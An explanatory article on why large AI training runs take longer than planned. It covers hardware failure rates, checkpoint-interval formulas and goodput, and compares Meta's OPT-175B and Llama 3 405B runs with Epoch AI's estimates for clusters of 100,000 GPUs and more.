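# Why large AI training runs overrun: hardware failures, restarts and loss spikes

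## How a large training run works and where its time goes

A training run is a continuous job, usually weeks long, in which a cluster of computers adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, start out random, and the run changes them a little at a time until the model predicts its training data well. The largest runs use thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and a few have used more than a hundred thousand.

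Large training runs rarely finish in the time the arithmetic alone would need. Chips break, the job restarts from a saved copy, and sometimes the training itself goes wrong and engineers discard work. A run's overrun is the extra calendar time or computation it takes because of interruptions. Overruns matter to developers, who pay for the cluster whether or not it makes progress, and to forecasters, because the length of training runs affects when new AI capabilities arrive. They also matter to lawmakers. Some laws count the computation behind a model in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) and regulate models above a certain number of FLOP, called a compute threshold, more heavily. An interrupted run uses some of its FLOP on work that never reaches the finished model.

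### One step, many chips

A run is a long series of nearly identical steps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta scheduled 1.2 million steps for the main training stage of Llama 3 405B, its 405-billion-parameter language model. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a step into five parts. The chips read a batch of data, run the model forward to get its predictions, and work backward to compute the gradient, which gives whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error. They then exchange gradients and update the parameters. The loss measures the prediction error. For a language model, it is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that came next. The loss falls steeply at first and then slowly for weeks, and engineers watch its curve for trouble.

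No single chip can hold a model of this size, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. Within a group, tensor parallelism splits individual tables of parameters between chips, and pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips. Each chip therefore needs results from other chips in its group many times during a step, and at the end of the step it needs the gradient summed across all groups.

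Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all chips must finish each step together, because if one group went ahead without the others' gradients, its copy of the model would drift away from theirs. A group that loses a chip loses a piece of the model, so one failure stops the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the communication software typically needs the full list of participating chips at the start, so after a failure every chip, including the healthy ones, has to set up its connections again.

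A chip that only slows down does nearly as much harm as one that fails, because the others wait for it at every step. It is also harder to find if it raises no error. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study by the Korean company Lablup of a 504-GPU cluster, cites work by Wu and colleagues on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. Slow machines affected 59% of the large training jobs on those clusters, and the affected jobs took about 35% longer on average.

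### Checkpoints, restarts and rollbacks

The standard protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the training state from which a run can resume. According to *MoFa* (2025), which presents a method for predicting training speed, a checkpoint contains the parameters, the optimiser's state and the seeds of the random-number generators. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, keeps running averages of past gradients for every parameter, which makes a checkpoint much bigger than the model that users eventually download. Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model from the AI company Reflection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says a full checkpoint took up 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per parameter, during pretraining, the first stage of training.

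A restart means resuming a stopped run from its latest checkpoint. A rollback means resuming from an earlier one, which discards more finished work.

Reading the checkpoint back is only one stage of a restart. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FFTrainer*, timed the whole sequence. First, the system has to notice the failure. Because the surviving chips are waiting for a message, it may notice only when the wait times out, and the default limit in Nvidia's communication library is ten minutes. Then the cluster prepares a replacement machine and installs the software, which takes minutes. The chips then rebuild their network connections, and after that each loads its share of the checkpoint. On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average.

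A run has to roll back to an earlier checkpoint when the latest one is bad. Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without raising an error, makes this difficult because training continues and the run may save several checkpoints before anyone notices. Such corruption is routine in large runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of Llama 3 training and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

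### Goodput and utilisation

Two percentages describe how well a run uses its time, and they measure different things.

Goodput is the share of a run's clock time spent on steps that are kept in the final model. Reflection uses this definition for Beam, and counts as unproductive the time spent detecting a failure, rescheduling the job, starting its processes and loading the checkpoint, plus the progress lost by going back to that checkpoint. Meta reports a similar measure, effective training time, which is useful training time divided by elapsed time. For Llama 3 it was above 90%.

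Utilisation, usually abbreviated MFU for "model FLOPs utilisation", is the model's useful arithmetic per second as a share of the chips' theoretical peak. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, gives it as a formula:

MFU = (observed model FLOP per second) ÷ (peak FLOP per second of all chips) × 100

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). Beam activates only 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token, so each token takes about 140 billion FLOP. One of Reflection's chips can in theory do 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. At the 21% utilisation that Reflection reached in steady running, a chip handles roughly 3,400 tokens a second, so one chip would need more than 200 years to process Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens.

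Utilisation never comes close to 100%, since chips spend much of each step moving data and waiting for one another. Llama 3 reached 38 to 43%. Beam's 21% is hard to compare with this because the two models have different designs and ran on different chips. Low utilisation makes a run longer, but it causes an overrun only when it is lower than the developer planned for.

A hypothetical ten-hour stretch of training shows how the two measures can differ. The cluster normally runs at 40% utilisation, saves a checkpoint every hour, and loses a chip at 5:30. For simplicity, saving takes no time.

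| Clock | What happens | Steps kept? | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–5:00 | Normal training | Yes | 40% |
| 5:00–5:30 | Normal training, until the chip fails | No | 40% |
| 5:30–5:40 | Restart from the 5:00 checkpoint | No steps run | 0% |
| 5:40–6:10 | Training resumes at half speed | Yes | 20% |
| 6:10–10:00 | Normal training | Yes | 40% |

The kept steps fill 560 of the 600 minutes, so goodput is 93%. The cluster ends the day 55 minutes behind an uninterrupted run. It lost 30 minutes to discarded work, 10 to the restart, and 15 because half an hour of the kept steps ran at half speed. Goodput includes only the first two losses. The slow running lowers utilisation instead, from 40% to 39% on average over all the steps that ran.

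Reflection confirmed the slow half hour in Beam, whose speed recovered only gradually after each restart. Over the whole run, this warm-up lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%. Beam's overall goodput of 77.0% does not account for this loss.

### Why failures grow with the cluster

Mean time between failures is the average time a chip or a whole cluster runs before something stops it. A single chip might average 50,000 hours, a little under six years. If chips fail independently, their failure rates add up, so a synchronous job on N such chips stops on average every 50,000/N hours. With 16,384 chips, that is every 3.05 hours, and the job has about one chance in 2,600 of running for a full day without a stop.

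The 50,000 hours is roughly what Meta's experience implies. Llama 3's training was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or once every 3.1 hours. The per-GPU figure includes failures in servers, cables, switches and software. GPU faults alone caused 58.7% of the interruptions, or one every 5.3 hours for the cluster and one every 86,000 hours or so per GPU. This agrees well with Zhao and colleagues' estimate that most commodity GPUs run for 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures.

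Extended to 100,000 chips, the same division gives a failure every half hour. Erben and colleagues, whom Lablup cites, arrived at the same estimate.

The rule is only a rough guide across different clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta, against 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 run (a figure that seems to include planned stops). Sixteen times as many chips brought only about three times as many failures, probably in part because some causes, such as software bugs, stop a small job as readily as a large one, and in part because the largest clusters get the most attention. Lablup's 480-GPU job ran 56.2 hours between abnormal stops, or about 27,000 hours per chip. Hours between failures per chip therefore vary at least sixfold across clusters, and a forecast for a new cluster based on another's rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

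### How often to save

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work that has to be repeated after a failure. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) estimates the interval that minimizes the total time lost for mainframe jobs, and *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) refines that estimate. People who train language models still use the result.

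Let C be the time a checkpoint takes, T the interval between checkpoints, R the time a restart takes and M the mean time between failures. Between two failures the run saves M/T times, at a cost of C each. The failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys T/2 of work, and then the restart takes R. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, add these up as the time lost per failure. Dividing by M gives the share of time lost:

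share lost ≈ C/T + (T/2 + R)/M

Longer intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2CM)

R does not appear in it. A slow restart hurts, but saving more or less often does nothing about it.

For the 16,384-chip cluster, M = 183 minutes. If C = 1 minute and R = 10 minutes, the best interval is √366, about 19 minutes, and the run loses about 16% of its time.

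| Interval | Saving | Repeated work | Restarts | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 10.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 18.2% |
| 19 min | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 15.9% |
| 30 min | 3.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 17.0% |
| 90 min | 1.1% | 24.6% | 5.5% | 31.2% |

At the best interval between saves, saving and repeated work take the same amount of time. Halving or doubling that interval adds less than three percentage points to the time lost. A run that needs 50 days of clean training would take about 59 on these assumptions. More careful versions of the formula barely change the best interval. Daly's gives 18.5 minutes, and the version Saxena and colleagues derive to maximize the share of useful time gives 20.7.

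Not all recent runs follow the rule. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same square root from scratch and reports a save every 48 minutes, which would be optimal with, for example, one failure a day and 48 seconds per save. Lablup later checked its own cluster, where saves took 18 to 32 seconds, and found that the interval in the longest phase of training was 133.5 minutes, three times the optimum. Saving and repeated work together took 2.2% of the time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval. A poor choice of interval wastes little time when failures are more than two days apart.

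The most important of several assumptions in the formula that no longer hold is that training stops for the whole of each save. Most large runs now copy the state into the host computer's memory and write it to disk in the background. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) measured a pause of 8.4 seconds with this method and 28.6 seconds without it for a small 3-billion-parameter model. If C in the example falls to 5 seconds, the best interval drops to five and a half minutes and the loss to about 8.5%, nearly two thirds of which is restart time. The interval can't be shorter than the time a background write takes, because each write has to finish before the next begins.

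Because saving takes so little time, restarts account for most of the lost time. Restart time is constant in the formula, but in practice part of it grows with the cluster, since more chips have more connections to rebuild. Salpekar and colleagues measured about ten minutes for a full restart on roughly 100,000 GPUs. A restart of that length is tolerable every three hours, but every half hour it takes up a third of the total time.

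The simple model also becomes less accurate when failures are frequent. Daly compared it with simulated jobs whose saves took 5 minutes and whose restarts took 10. The model worked well with 24 hours between failures, began to go wrong at 6 hours and failed completely at 15 minutes.

Failures also do not arrive at random. Young noted that they cluster in practice because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't", but he assumed randomness to keep the math simple. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times a machine was left out of a large job.

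Finally, the formula assumes that someone notices an error immediately. Saxena and colleagues point out that if an error surfaces only after several checkpoints, the run must go back to one saved before the fault, so it has to keep more than one. If engineers take five hours to discover a corrupted number, the run loses five hours of work, compared with nine or ten minutes for an ordinary failure in the example above.

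### Where the extra time comes from

The formula covers the time spent saving checkpoints, repeating lost work and restarting. Runs also overrun for reasons that no checkpoint schedule can fix. Some of these only add calendar time, while others also use FLOP on discarded results, so they do not all show up in the same statistics.

| Source of overrun | What happens | Lowers goodput? | Wastes FLOP? |
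|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Chips stand idle until the restart finishes | Yes | No |
| Lost work | The run repeats the steps since the last checkpoint | Yes | Yes |
| Slow warm-up | Steps after a restart run below normal speed | No | No |
| Loss spikes | The loss jumps; engineers wait or roll back | Only after a rollback | Only after a rollback |
| Waiting for machines | The job queues, or lacks replacements | If the clock is running | No |
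| Changes of plan | The cluster does other work, or the run starts over | Often | If the run starts over |

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, which may fade by itself or ruin the run. Its causes range from faulty chips to the training recipe. Some runs have many more spikes than others. Meta saw few while training Llama 3 and never had to step in to correct one. Reflection alerted its on-call engineers whenever the loss or the gradients strayed far from their recent average.

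Waiting for machines is worst where the developer does not control the cluster. On an oversubscribed public supercomputer, Xie and colleagues note, a crash can end the job's reservation and send the user back into the queue. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models trained on a new public machine, describes a milder problem. After each error, someone had to submit a new job by hand, although linking jobs in advance avoided much of this. New hardware also brings more faulty chips, maintenance and testing. Spare machines help only while some are available. Lablup's cluster had three spares for a 60-machine job, and operators often used them for single-machine work, partly to keep suspect machines out of the main run.

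Time lost to changes of plan is the hardest to see in published figures. Of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54 days, 47 were planned, for maintenance or for changes to the configuration or the data. Reflection's goodput for Beam includes 1.7 days in which the cluster was used for something else. A mistake in the plan can waste more training time than any broken chip. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with newly released accelerators, describes a run in which part of the network had badly chosen starting values. Engineers took 14 days to find the cause, and the mistake wasted 15 days of training. In another case, engineers took four days to diagnose a numerical bug in one component, but it wasted only 0.03 days of training (about 43 minutes), so the delay would barely show up in a log of discarded computation.

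## Restarts in Meta's OPT-175B and Llama 3 405B runs

Meta has published detailed failure records for two of its training runs, OPT-175B in 2021–22 and Llama 3 405B in 2024. OPT-175B took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the computing alone required. The Llama 3 run used a cluster 16 times the size and stopped about five times as often, but it still spent over 90% of its time on useful training, mostly because its stops were shorter.

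### OPT-175B's three months

OPT-175B is a 175-billion-parameter language model that Meta built to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta trained it between November 2021 and January 2022 on a cluster rented from a cloud provider. It released the model in May 2022 with a 114-page logbook in which the engineers on duty recorded what went wrong and how they responded. In its announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI said it published these notes partly to show how much human work a run takes when the machines or the training become unstable.

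*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes from a talk by Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT-175B paper. According to the notes, five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months and had calculated that training would take 33 days of continuous computing. The plan left two months to design and tune the model.

The team spent the first month on about ten false starts. It began with settings from another Meta project, tried those published for GPT-3, and often went back to its earlier settings. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes on the logbook, adds that a bug in the code that split tables of parameters between chips made some of these runs worthless. Run 11 was the first at full scale. The team watched its training curves, changed several settings, and abandoned it for run 12, which became the released model after many more restarts.

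The engineers also learned to keep some GPUs as spares. The provider had allotted them 1,024, and the run used 992. If each machine held eight GPUs, as is usual for this type of chip, the job ran on 124 machines with four in reserve.

### A week on call

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts of the OPT-175B run in two months, and that the team replaced more than 100 machines. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines for faults, took the suspect ones out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint.

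The team had replaced far more machines than the number of times it had manually restarted the job, so Zhang and colleagues estimated that another 70 or more restarts had happened automatically. This estimate is rough because it treats each replaced machine as one restart, though in one log entry an engineer replaces machines 1 and 39 together. It also misses any restart after which no machine was replaced.

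These numbers work out to an average of 12 or 13 hardware restarts a week, about four of them manual. Over the whole run, the team replaced the equivalent of 80% of the cluster. Some weeks were much worse. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period, about one every eight hours.

One log entry reproduced in the course notes reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", meaning that a machine had failed and someone was putting the job back in the queue. The label 12.52a apparently marks one of many continuations of run 12. Other entries record a failure at around step 1,950, a plan to swap out machine 68, and the replacement of machines 1 and 39 through the provider's web interface.

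At least once, the provider caused the trouble. In a Hacker News thread that nharada started, another reader quoted an entry in which the provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while replenishing the spare machines.

The team was under pressure to keep the cluster busy because idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, or $60,000 a day, according to a logbook entry. A failure in the middle of the night could easily stop training for several hours if an engineer had to wake up, test the machines and find the bad one.

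This way of working was normal at the time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of jobs on another organisation's clusters, found that existing training frameworks did not support automatic recovery. Developers took turns on call, watching for errors, silent hangs and loss spikes that did not fade, and usually restarted jobs by hand. The study also found that short jobs, which test a model rather than train it, rarely hit hardware trouble. On one cluster, no GPU failed during any of them, probably because they finish quickly and put less strain on the chips. Short tests are therefore a poor guide to how often a two-month run will stop.

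### Changing the recipe mid-run

In addition to the hardware failures, the loss diverged several times, meaning it climbed and did not come back down. The team's main remedy was to roll back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters.

Zhang and colleagues had to choose the checkpoint carefully, because a run resumed too close to the divergence would diverge again. They used two signals. The run used 16-bit numbers, which are so coarse that small gradients can round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a scaling factor that it adjusts during training. The factor tended to fall sharply towards zero when the loss diverged, so the engineers looked for a checkpoint where it was still at least 1. They also wanted the outputs of the model's last layer to shrink after that point instead of growing without limit.

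They tried other changes too, with mixed success:

| Change during the run | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, from an earlier checkpoint | The run recovered and continued |
| Stricter limit on gradient size, from 1.0 to 0.3 | Training became more stable early on |
| Plain gradient descent in place of the AdamW optimiser | Progress soon stalled, and the team switched back |
| Resetting the scaling factor | Rescued the run after some divergences but not others |
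| Newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's training library | Steadier numbers in the last layer, and faster steps |

The team originally planned for the learning rate to rise for 2,000 steps and then fall smoothly to a tenth of its peak over 300 billion tokens. Instead, they repeatedly changed it by hand, which visibly affected how well the model predicted text it had not trained on. Zhang said in a talk that most decisions came out of debate within the team rather than systematic experiments, and that many of the instabilities were hard to reproduce on smaller models. A 66-billion-parameter version that the team trained for comparison was even less stable than OPT-175B.

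The changes make it hard to divide the lost time by cause. A rollback after a divergence and a restart after a GPU failure both delay the end of the run, and the published totals combine them.

### How much time OPT-175B lost

Meta gave no goodput figure for the run, but its other numbers allow an estimate. It put the training computation at 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP. Zhang and colleagues report that each GPU reached up to 147 trillion FLOP per second. On 1,024 GPUs:

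1,024 × 147 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

4.30 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

This is the 33 days in the original plan. The run lasted 63 days, from November 5 to January 6 inclusive, although Zhang has elsewhere given 56. The planned 33 days are 52% of the longer figure and 59% of the shorter. With the 992 GPUs that actually ran the job, the computing takes 34 days, which raises the range to 54–61%.

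The result, often called uptime, is closer to goodput because it counts repeated and discarded steps as lost. It also assumes that the chips always ran at their best speed. If they averaged less than 147 trillion FLOP per second, the cluster was running for more than the estimated 52–59% of the two months.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues, in *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors*, interpret the logbook as showing a 54-day run with 18 days, or 33%, spent on errors. That fits the estimate above fairly well. The model needed 33 or 34 of the remaining 36 days at full speed, and repeated steps and slow stretches could account for the rest.

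The 2024 survey puts the loss much higher, at 56% of the total time, possibly because it counts FLOP differently. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for 300 billion tokens, about a quarter less than Meta's total. On that count the run needed only 25 of the 56 days, a loss of 55%. Meta's total is probably higher because it includes the work of computing some intermediate results twice to save memory. The speed of 147 trillion FLOP per second probably includes that work too. If so, the 25-day figure mixes two ways of counting, and 33 days is the better number.

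The 33-day run seems to have overrun by 23 to 30 days. At $2,500 an hour, the extra time cost between $1.4 million and $1.8 million. These estimates exclude the month of false starts.

### Llama 3 405B's 54 days

Meta trained Llama 3 on its own production clusters. The largest had about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the generation after the A100, and Llama 3 405B used up to 16,384 of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* sorts the 419 unexpected interruptions in a 54-day window by cause. The table gives Meta's counts and shares recalculated from them.

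| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Communication time-out, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
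| GPU cooling contact or sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
| Other machine parts (disks, power supplies, CPUs and so on) | 14 | 3.3% |
| Other software dependency | 2 | 0.5% |

Meta's table lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 30.1% of interruptions, evidently a misprint for 35.3%. The count is 148 out of 419, and the printed shares add up to only about 95%. Meta's text repeats the error, attributing 58.7% of interruptions to GPUs, while the counts give 268 out of 419, or 64%. By these counts, a GPU fault stopped the job every 4.8 hours on average, and the average GPU ran about 79,000 hours between faults, rather than the 86,000 implied by the printed share.

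Meta's statement that hardware caused about 78% of the interruptions is probably unaffected. Faults in GPUs and other machine parts, unplanned maintenance and unexplained time-outs account for 328 of the 419 interruptions, or 78%. That total seems to exclude network switches and cables, which would raise the share to 87%.

GPUs are much less reliable than the other parts of the machines. Each of the 2,048 machines had eight GPUs and two CPUs. GPU problems caused one interruption for every 61 GPUs in the job, while CPU problems caused one for every 2,048 CPUs. Software bugs caused 54 interruptions, more than any part of the machines except the GPUs.

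The 47 planned interruptions, which bring the total to 466, included updates to the training data. Meta raised the share of text in languages other than English, added more mathematics, and used less text from sources it later judged to be lower quality. These changes were meant to make the finished model better at particular tasks, whereas OPT-175B's engineers had mostly changed settings because the run was failing.

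Meta's automation handled nearly all of the 466 interruptions, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times. Even if interruptions caused all of the lost time (10% of 54 days, or 130 hours), they averaged about 17 minutes each.

### Comparing the two runs

| | OPT-175B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 992 | Up to 16,384 |
| Period | Whole run, 56–63 days | 54 days of a longer run |
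| Unexpected stops | 105 or more, hardware only | 419, all causes |
| Stops per 1,000 machines per day | 13–15 | 3.8 |
| Stops that needed an engineer | At least 35 | 3 |
| Average time lost per stop | 5–7 hours | At most 17 minutes |
| Useful share of the time | 52–59% | Over 90% |

The figure of five to seven hours for OPT-175B is on the high side, because it is the whole overrun, including time lost to divergences, divided by the number of hardware restarts alone. With Zhu and colleagues' 18 days, it would be about four hours. Either way, OPT-175B lost at least 14 times as much time per stop as Llama 3.

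Llama 3's machines also failed less often, at between a quarter and a third of the rate of OPT-175B's, but this alone would not have been enough. The Llama 3 cluster stopped every 2.8 hours on average, so if each stop had taken four hours, it would have spent more time recovering than training. If its machines had instead failed as often as OPT-175B's and each stop had still taken 17 minutes, the run would have stopped about every 50 minutes and lost roughly a third of its time, which is no worse than OPT-175B.

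Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's failure rate has continued to fall, to 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 machines per day on a later job with about 32,000 GPUs.

Newer chips explain little of the drop. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, is almost the same size as OPT-175B and was trained in 2022 on 384 A100s, the same type of chip. The 2024 survey reports that BLOOM had one or two GPU failures a week, or one per 32,000 to 65,000 hours of GPU time. OPT-175B had a hardware restart every 13,000 to 14,000 hours. BLOOM's figure covers only GPU failures, so the two rates are not quite comparable. But if GPUs caused 64% of OPT-175B's hardware restarts, the same share as for Llama 3's interruptions, OPT-175B had a GPU-related restart every 20,000 to 22,000 hours, still much more often than BLOOM had a GPU failure.

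The rented cluster is a more likely cause. Zhang said in her talk that the team had no access to parts of the hardware and software it ran on. Another advantage of BLOOM's small cluster was that a team can restart by hand and lose very little when only one or two GPUs fail a week. On 16,384 GPUs, restarting by hand would mean a call-out every few hours.

### What made Llama 3's restarts cheaper

The biggest change was that software did most of the work that OPT-175B's engineers had done at night. Meta scheduled Llama 3's job with its company-wide system, and it reports reducing the time the job took to start and to save checkpoints. When Meta moved the Llama work from its research supercomputer to the clusters that run its products, it also chose a cluster design for "production-grade reliability", in the paper's words.

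Spare machines may also have helped. Llama 3 used at most 16,384 GPUs in a cluster of about 24,000. Meta does not describe the rest as a reserve, but a job on such a cluster would be much less likely to run out of replacements than one that had four spare machines and relied on its provider to restock them.

Checkpoints became fast enough to save often. Each of Llama 3's GPUs wrote between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes, so a full save was at most 66 terabytes. Meta's storage system spread the data over 7,500 servers and could take in 2 terabytes per second continuously and 7 at its peak. The largest possible save would take 33 seconds at the continuous rate and about 10 at the peak. However, every GPU wrote at once, which briefly saturated the storage network and then left it quiet until the next save. Meta said it aimed to shorten the time GPUs paused for each save and to save more often.

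Finding the faulty part had been the slow step in OPT-175B's manual restarts, and Meta built new tools to do this in the Llama 3 405B run. Some faults in the links between GPUs inside a machine never produce an error code, and since one stalled GPU holds up the rest, all 16,384 look equally stuck. Meta's software kept a running record of each GPU's most recent data exchanges, including how long each one took and which code had requested it. When an exchange timed out, the software automatically saved this record, so engineers could see which GPUs had sent their data and which had not. They could also turn on more detailed tracing without restarting the job.

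The same records also helped engineers find slow machines. Meta's tools ranked the exchanges that looked most suspicious, and engineers usually had to check only a few.

Llama 3's training recipe was also more stable. The team began with small batches of 4 million tokens, which steadied the early steps, and doubled the batch size twice during training. It summed gradients in 32-bit numbers. It also used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a far wider range than the one OPT-175B used, which makes rounding to zero much less likely. According to Teague, Zhang called not using bfloat16 an oversight. Better arithmetic cannot prevent every divergence, but Llama 3's team never had to roll back because of one, so it avoided a kind of loss that faster restarts could not have prevented.

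### What the 54 days leave out

The OPT-175B figures cover the whole run, including its bad weeks, while the Llama 3 figures cover a 54-day window that Meta selected. Meta did not say which days these were. By a rough calculation, the window covers a little under 60% of the run. One step at full scale processes 16 million tokens and needs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes about six seconds on 16,384 GPUs that each deliver 400 trillion FLOP per second. At 90% effective time, the cluster would complete about 700,000 steps in 54 days, out of the 1.2 million that Meta had scheduled.

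The remaining steps could have gone better or worse. Part of the run used only 8,192 GPUs, which should have meant fewer stops. But early trouble with new machines may fall outside the 54-day window. *TrainMover* notes that new hardware needs frequent bug fixes, security patches and firmware updates, so some of the maintenance may fall outside it too. Meta reports at least one maintenance interruption a day, slightly more than the 47 planned stops in 54 days, so either Meta's daily figure includes some unplanned maintenance or other periods had more maintenance.

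In the last stage of pretraining, Meta taught the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens by lengthening the training sequences in six steps over about 800 billion tokens. Each step needed a new configuration, and Meta moved to the next only once the model had recovered its earlier performance on short texts. It is unknown how many of the six changes fell within the 54 days.

The figure of over 90% may also not refer to the 54-day window, since Meta gives it for Llama 3 in general and lists the interruptions separately. If effective training time was lower in those 54 days than over the whole run, the average time lost per interruption could have exceeded 17 minutes. Effective time would have to be far lower for that average to approach OPT-175B's four hours or more.

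Like goodput, effective training time does not account for slowdowns. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs lowered their clock speed in the midday heat. A slowdown of that size throughout the 54 days would lose only about half a day to a day. Meta was more concerned about sudden changes in power draw. When thousands of GPUs stop together for a checkpoint or restart and then resume, the data centre's demand can jump instantly by tens of megawatts, which strains the grid. Meta called this an ongoing challenge for the larger models it planned to train next.

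## Failures and recovery on 100,000 GPUs

Clusters larger than Llama 3's stop more often and take longer to restart, so beyond some size a run would spend more time recovering than training. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI calculated that this size is tens of millions of GPUs or more. Two years later Meta reported on training with about 100,000 GPUs, a scale at which it expected a conventional run to waste more than half its time.

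### Epoch AI's calculation

In *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* (2024), Epoch AI assumed one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a rate it took from the Llama 3 run. At that rate, a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes. Llama 3 405B's full state is 4.86 terabytes, which takes about 2.5 seconds to save at 2 terabytes per second. Using the square-root rule for checkpoint intervals, Epoch AI found that the best interval for that run is about four minutes, and that saving checkpoints and repeating lost work together take up 2.1% of the run's time.

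To find the largest workable cluster, Epoch AI looked for the size at which failures come as often as one save takes:

50,000 hours ÷ 2.5 seconds ≈ 70 million GPUs

Training at that size would already take 2.7 times as long as an uninterrupted run, according to the more exact formula in Epoch AI's appendix.

Keeping checkpoints in GPU memory raises the limit. Each GPU sends its share of the state, at most 4 gigabytes for Llama 3, to four other GPUs. When a machine fails, a spare takes its place and copies the missing state from a surviving GPU, so the run doesn't depend on the speed of the storage system. Sending the four copies takes 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to about 560 million GPUs. Google had already used a version of this method. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, credits copies of the model in memory with raising the largest run's goodput from 85% to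 97%.

Epoch AI also scaled the model up with the cluster, since nobody would train a 405-billion-parameter model on millions of GPUs. This gave a limit of 94 billion GPUs if the network's total bandwidth grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, and about 9 × 10²¹ if bandwidth grows in proportion. Both figures are wrong because the calculation equates the model's total training computation with the cluster's computation per second, leaving out the length of the run. By that rule, 16,384 GPUs would train a model of about 260 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of Llama 3 405B. For a 90-day run, the model should be about 2,800 times larger, which lowers the limits to about 34 million and 10¹⁵ GPUs. Even 34 million is hundreds of times the size of Meta's cluster.

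The time a restart takes is the more serious problem. Epoch AI lists recovery as part of the time lost to a failure, but its formula includes only saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. Epoch AI separately estimated that reloading Llama 3's checkpoint takes about five minutes. At one failure every three hours, reloading alone would take up 2.8% of the run, more than the formula's 2.1%.

On larger clusters, restarts cause most of the lost time. If every failure stops all the chips for ten minutes, as in Meta's tests at about 100,000 GPUs, the share of time left for training is M ÷ (M + 10), where M is the minutes between failures. The table uses Epoch AI's failure rate and assumes that no work is lost.

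| GPUs | Time between failures | Share of time training | Equivalent uninterrupted GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 183 min | 95% | 15,500 |
| 100,000 | 30 min | 75% | 75,000 |
| 300,000 | 10 min | 50% | 150,000 |
| 1 million | 3 min | 23% | 231,000 |
| 10 million | 18 sec | 3% | 291,000 |

Going from 100,000 GPUs to a million triples the useful work, and no cluster could do the work of more than 300,000 uninterrupted GPUs. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds only if a failure doesn't stop the whole cluster for minutes, a condition it didn't state. It did acknowledge that much engineering remained and that replacement machines would have to be ready immediately. It estimated that a million-GPU cluster would need about 480 spare machines, under 0.4% of the total, if repairs took a day.

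### Meta's 32,000-GPU job

Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 machines a day and achieved 95–97% effective training time. With roughly 4,000 machines, the job was interrupted about every 2.6 hours. At that rate, the 678 unexpected interruptions that Meta sorted by cause would have taken about ten weeks to accumulate.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
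|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices (GPUs, disks and other parts on a machine's internal links) | 122 | 18.0% |
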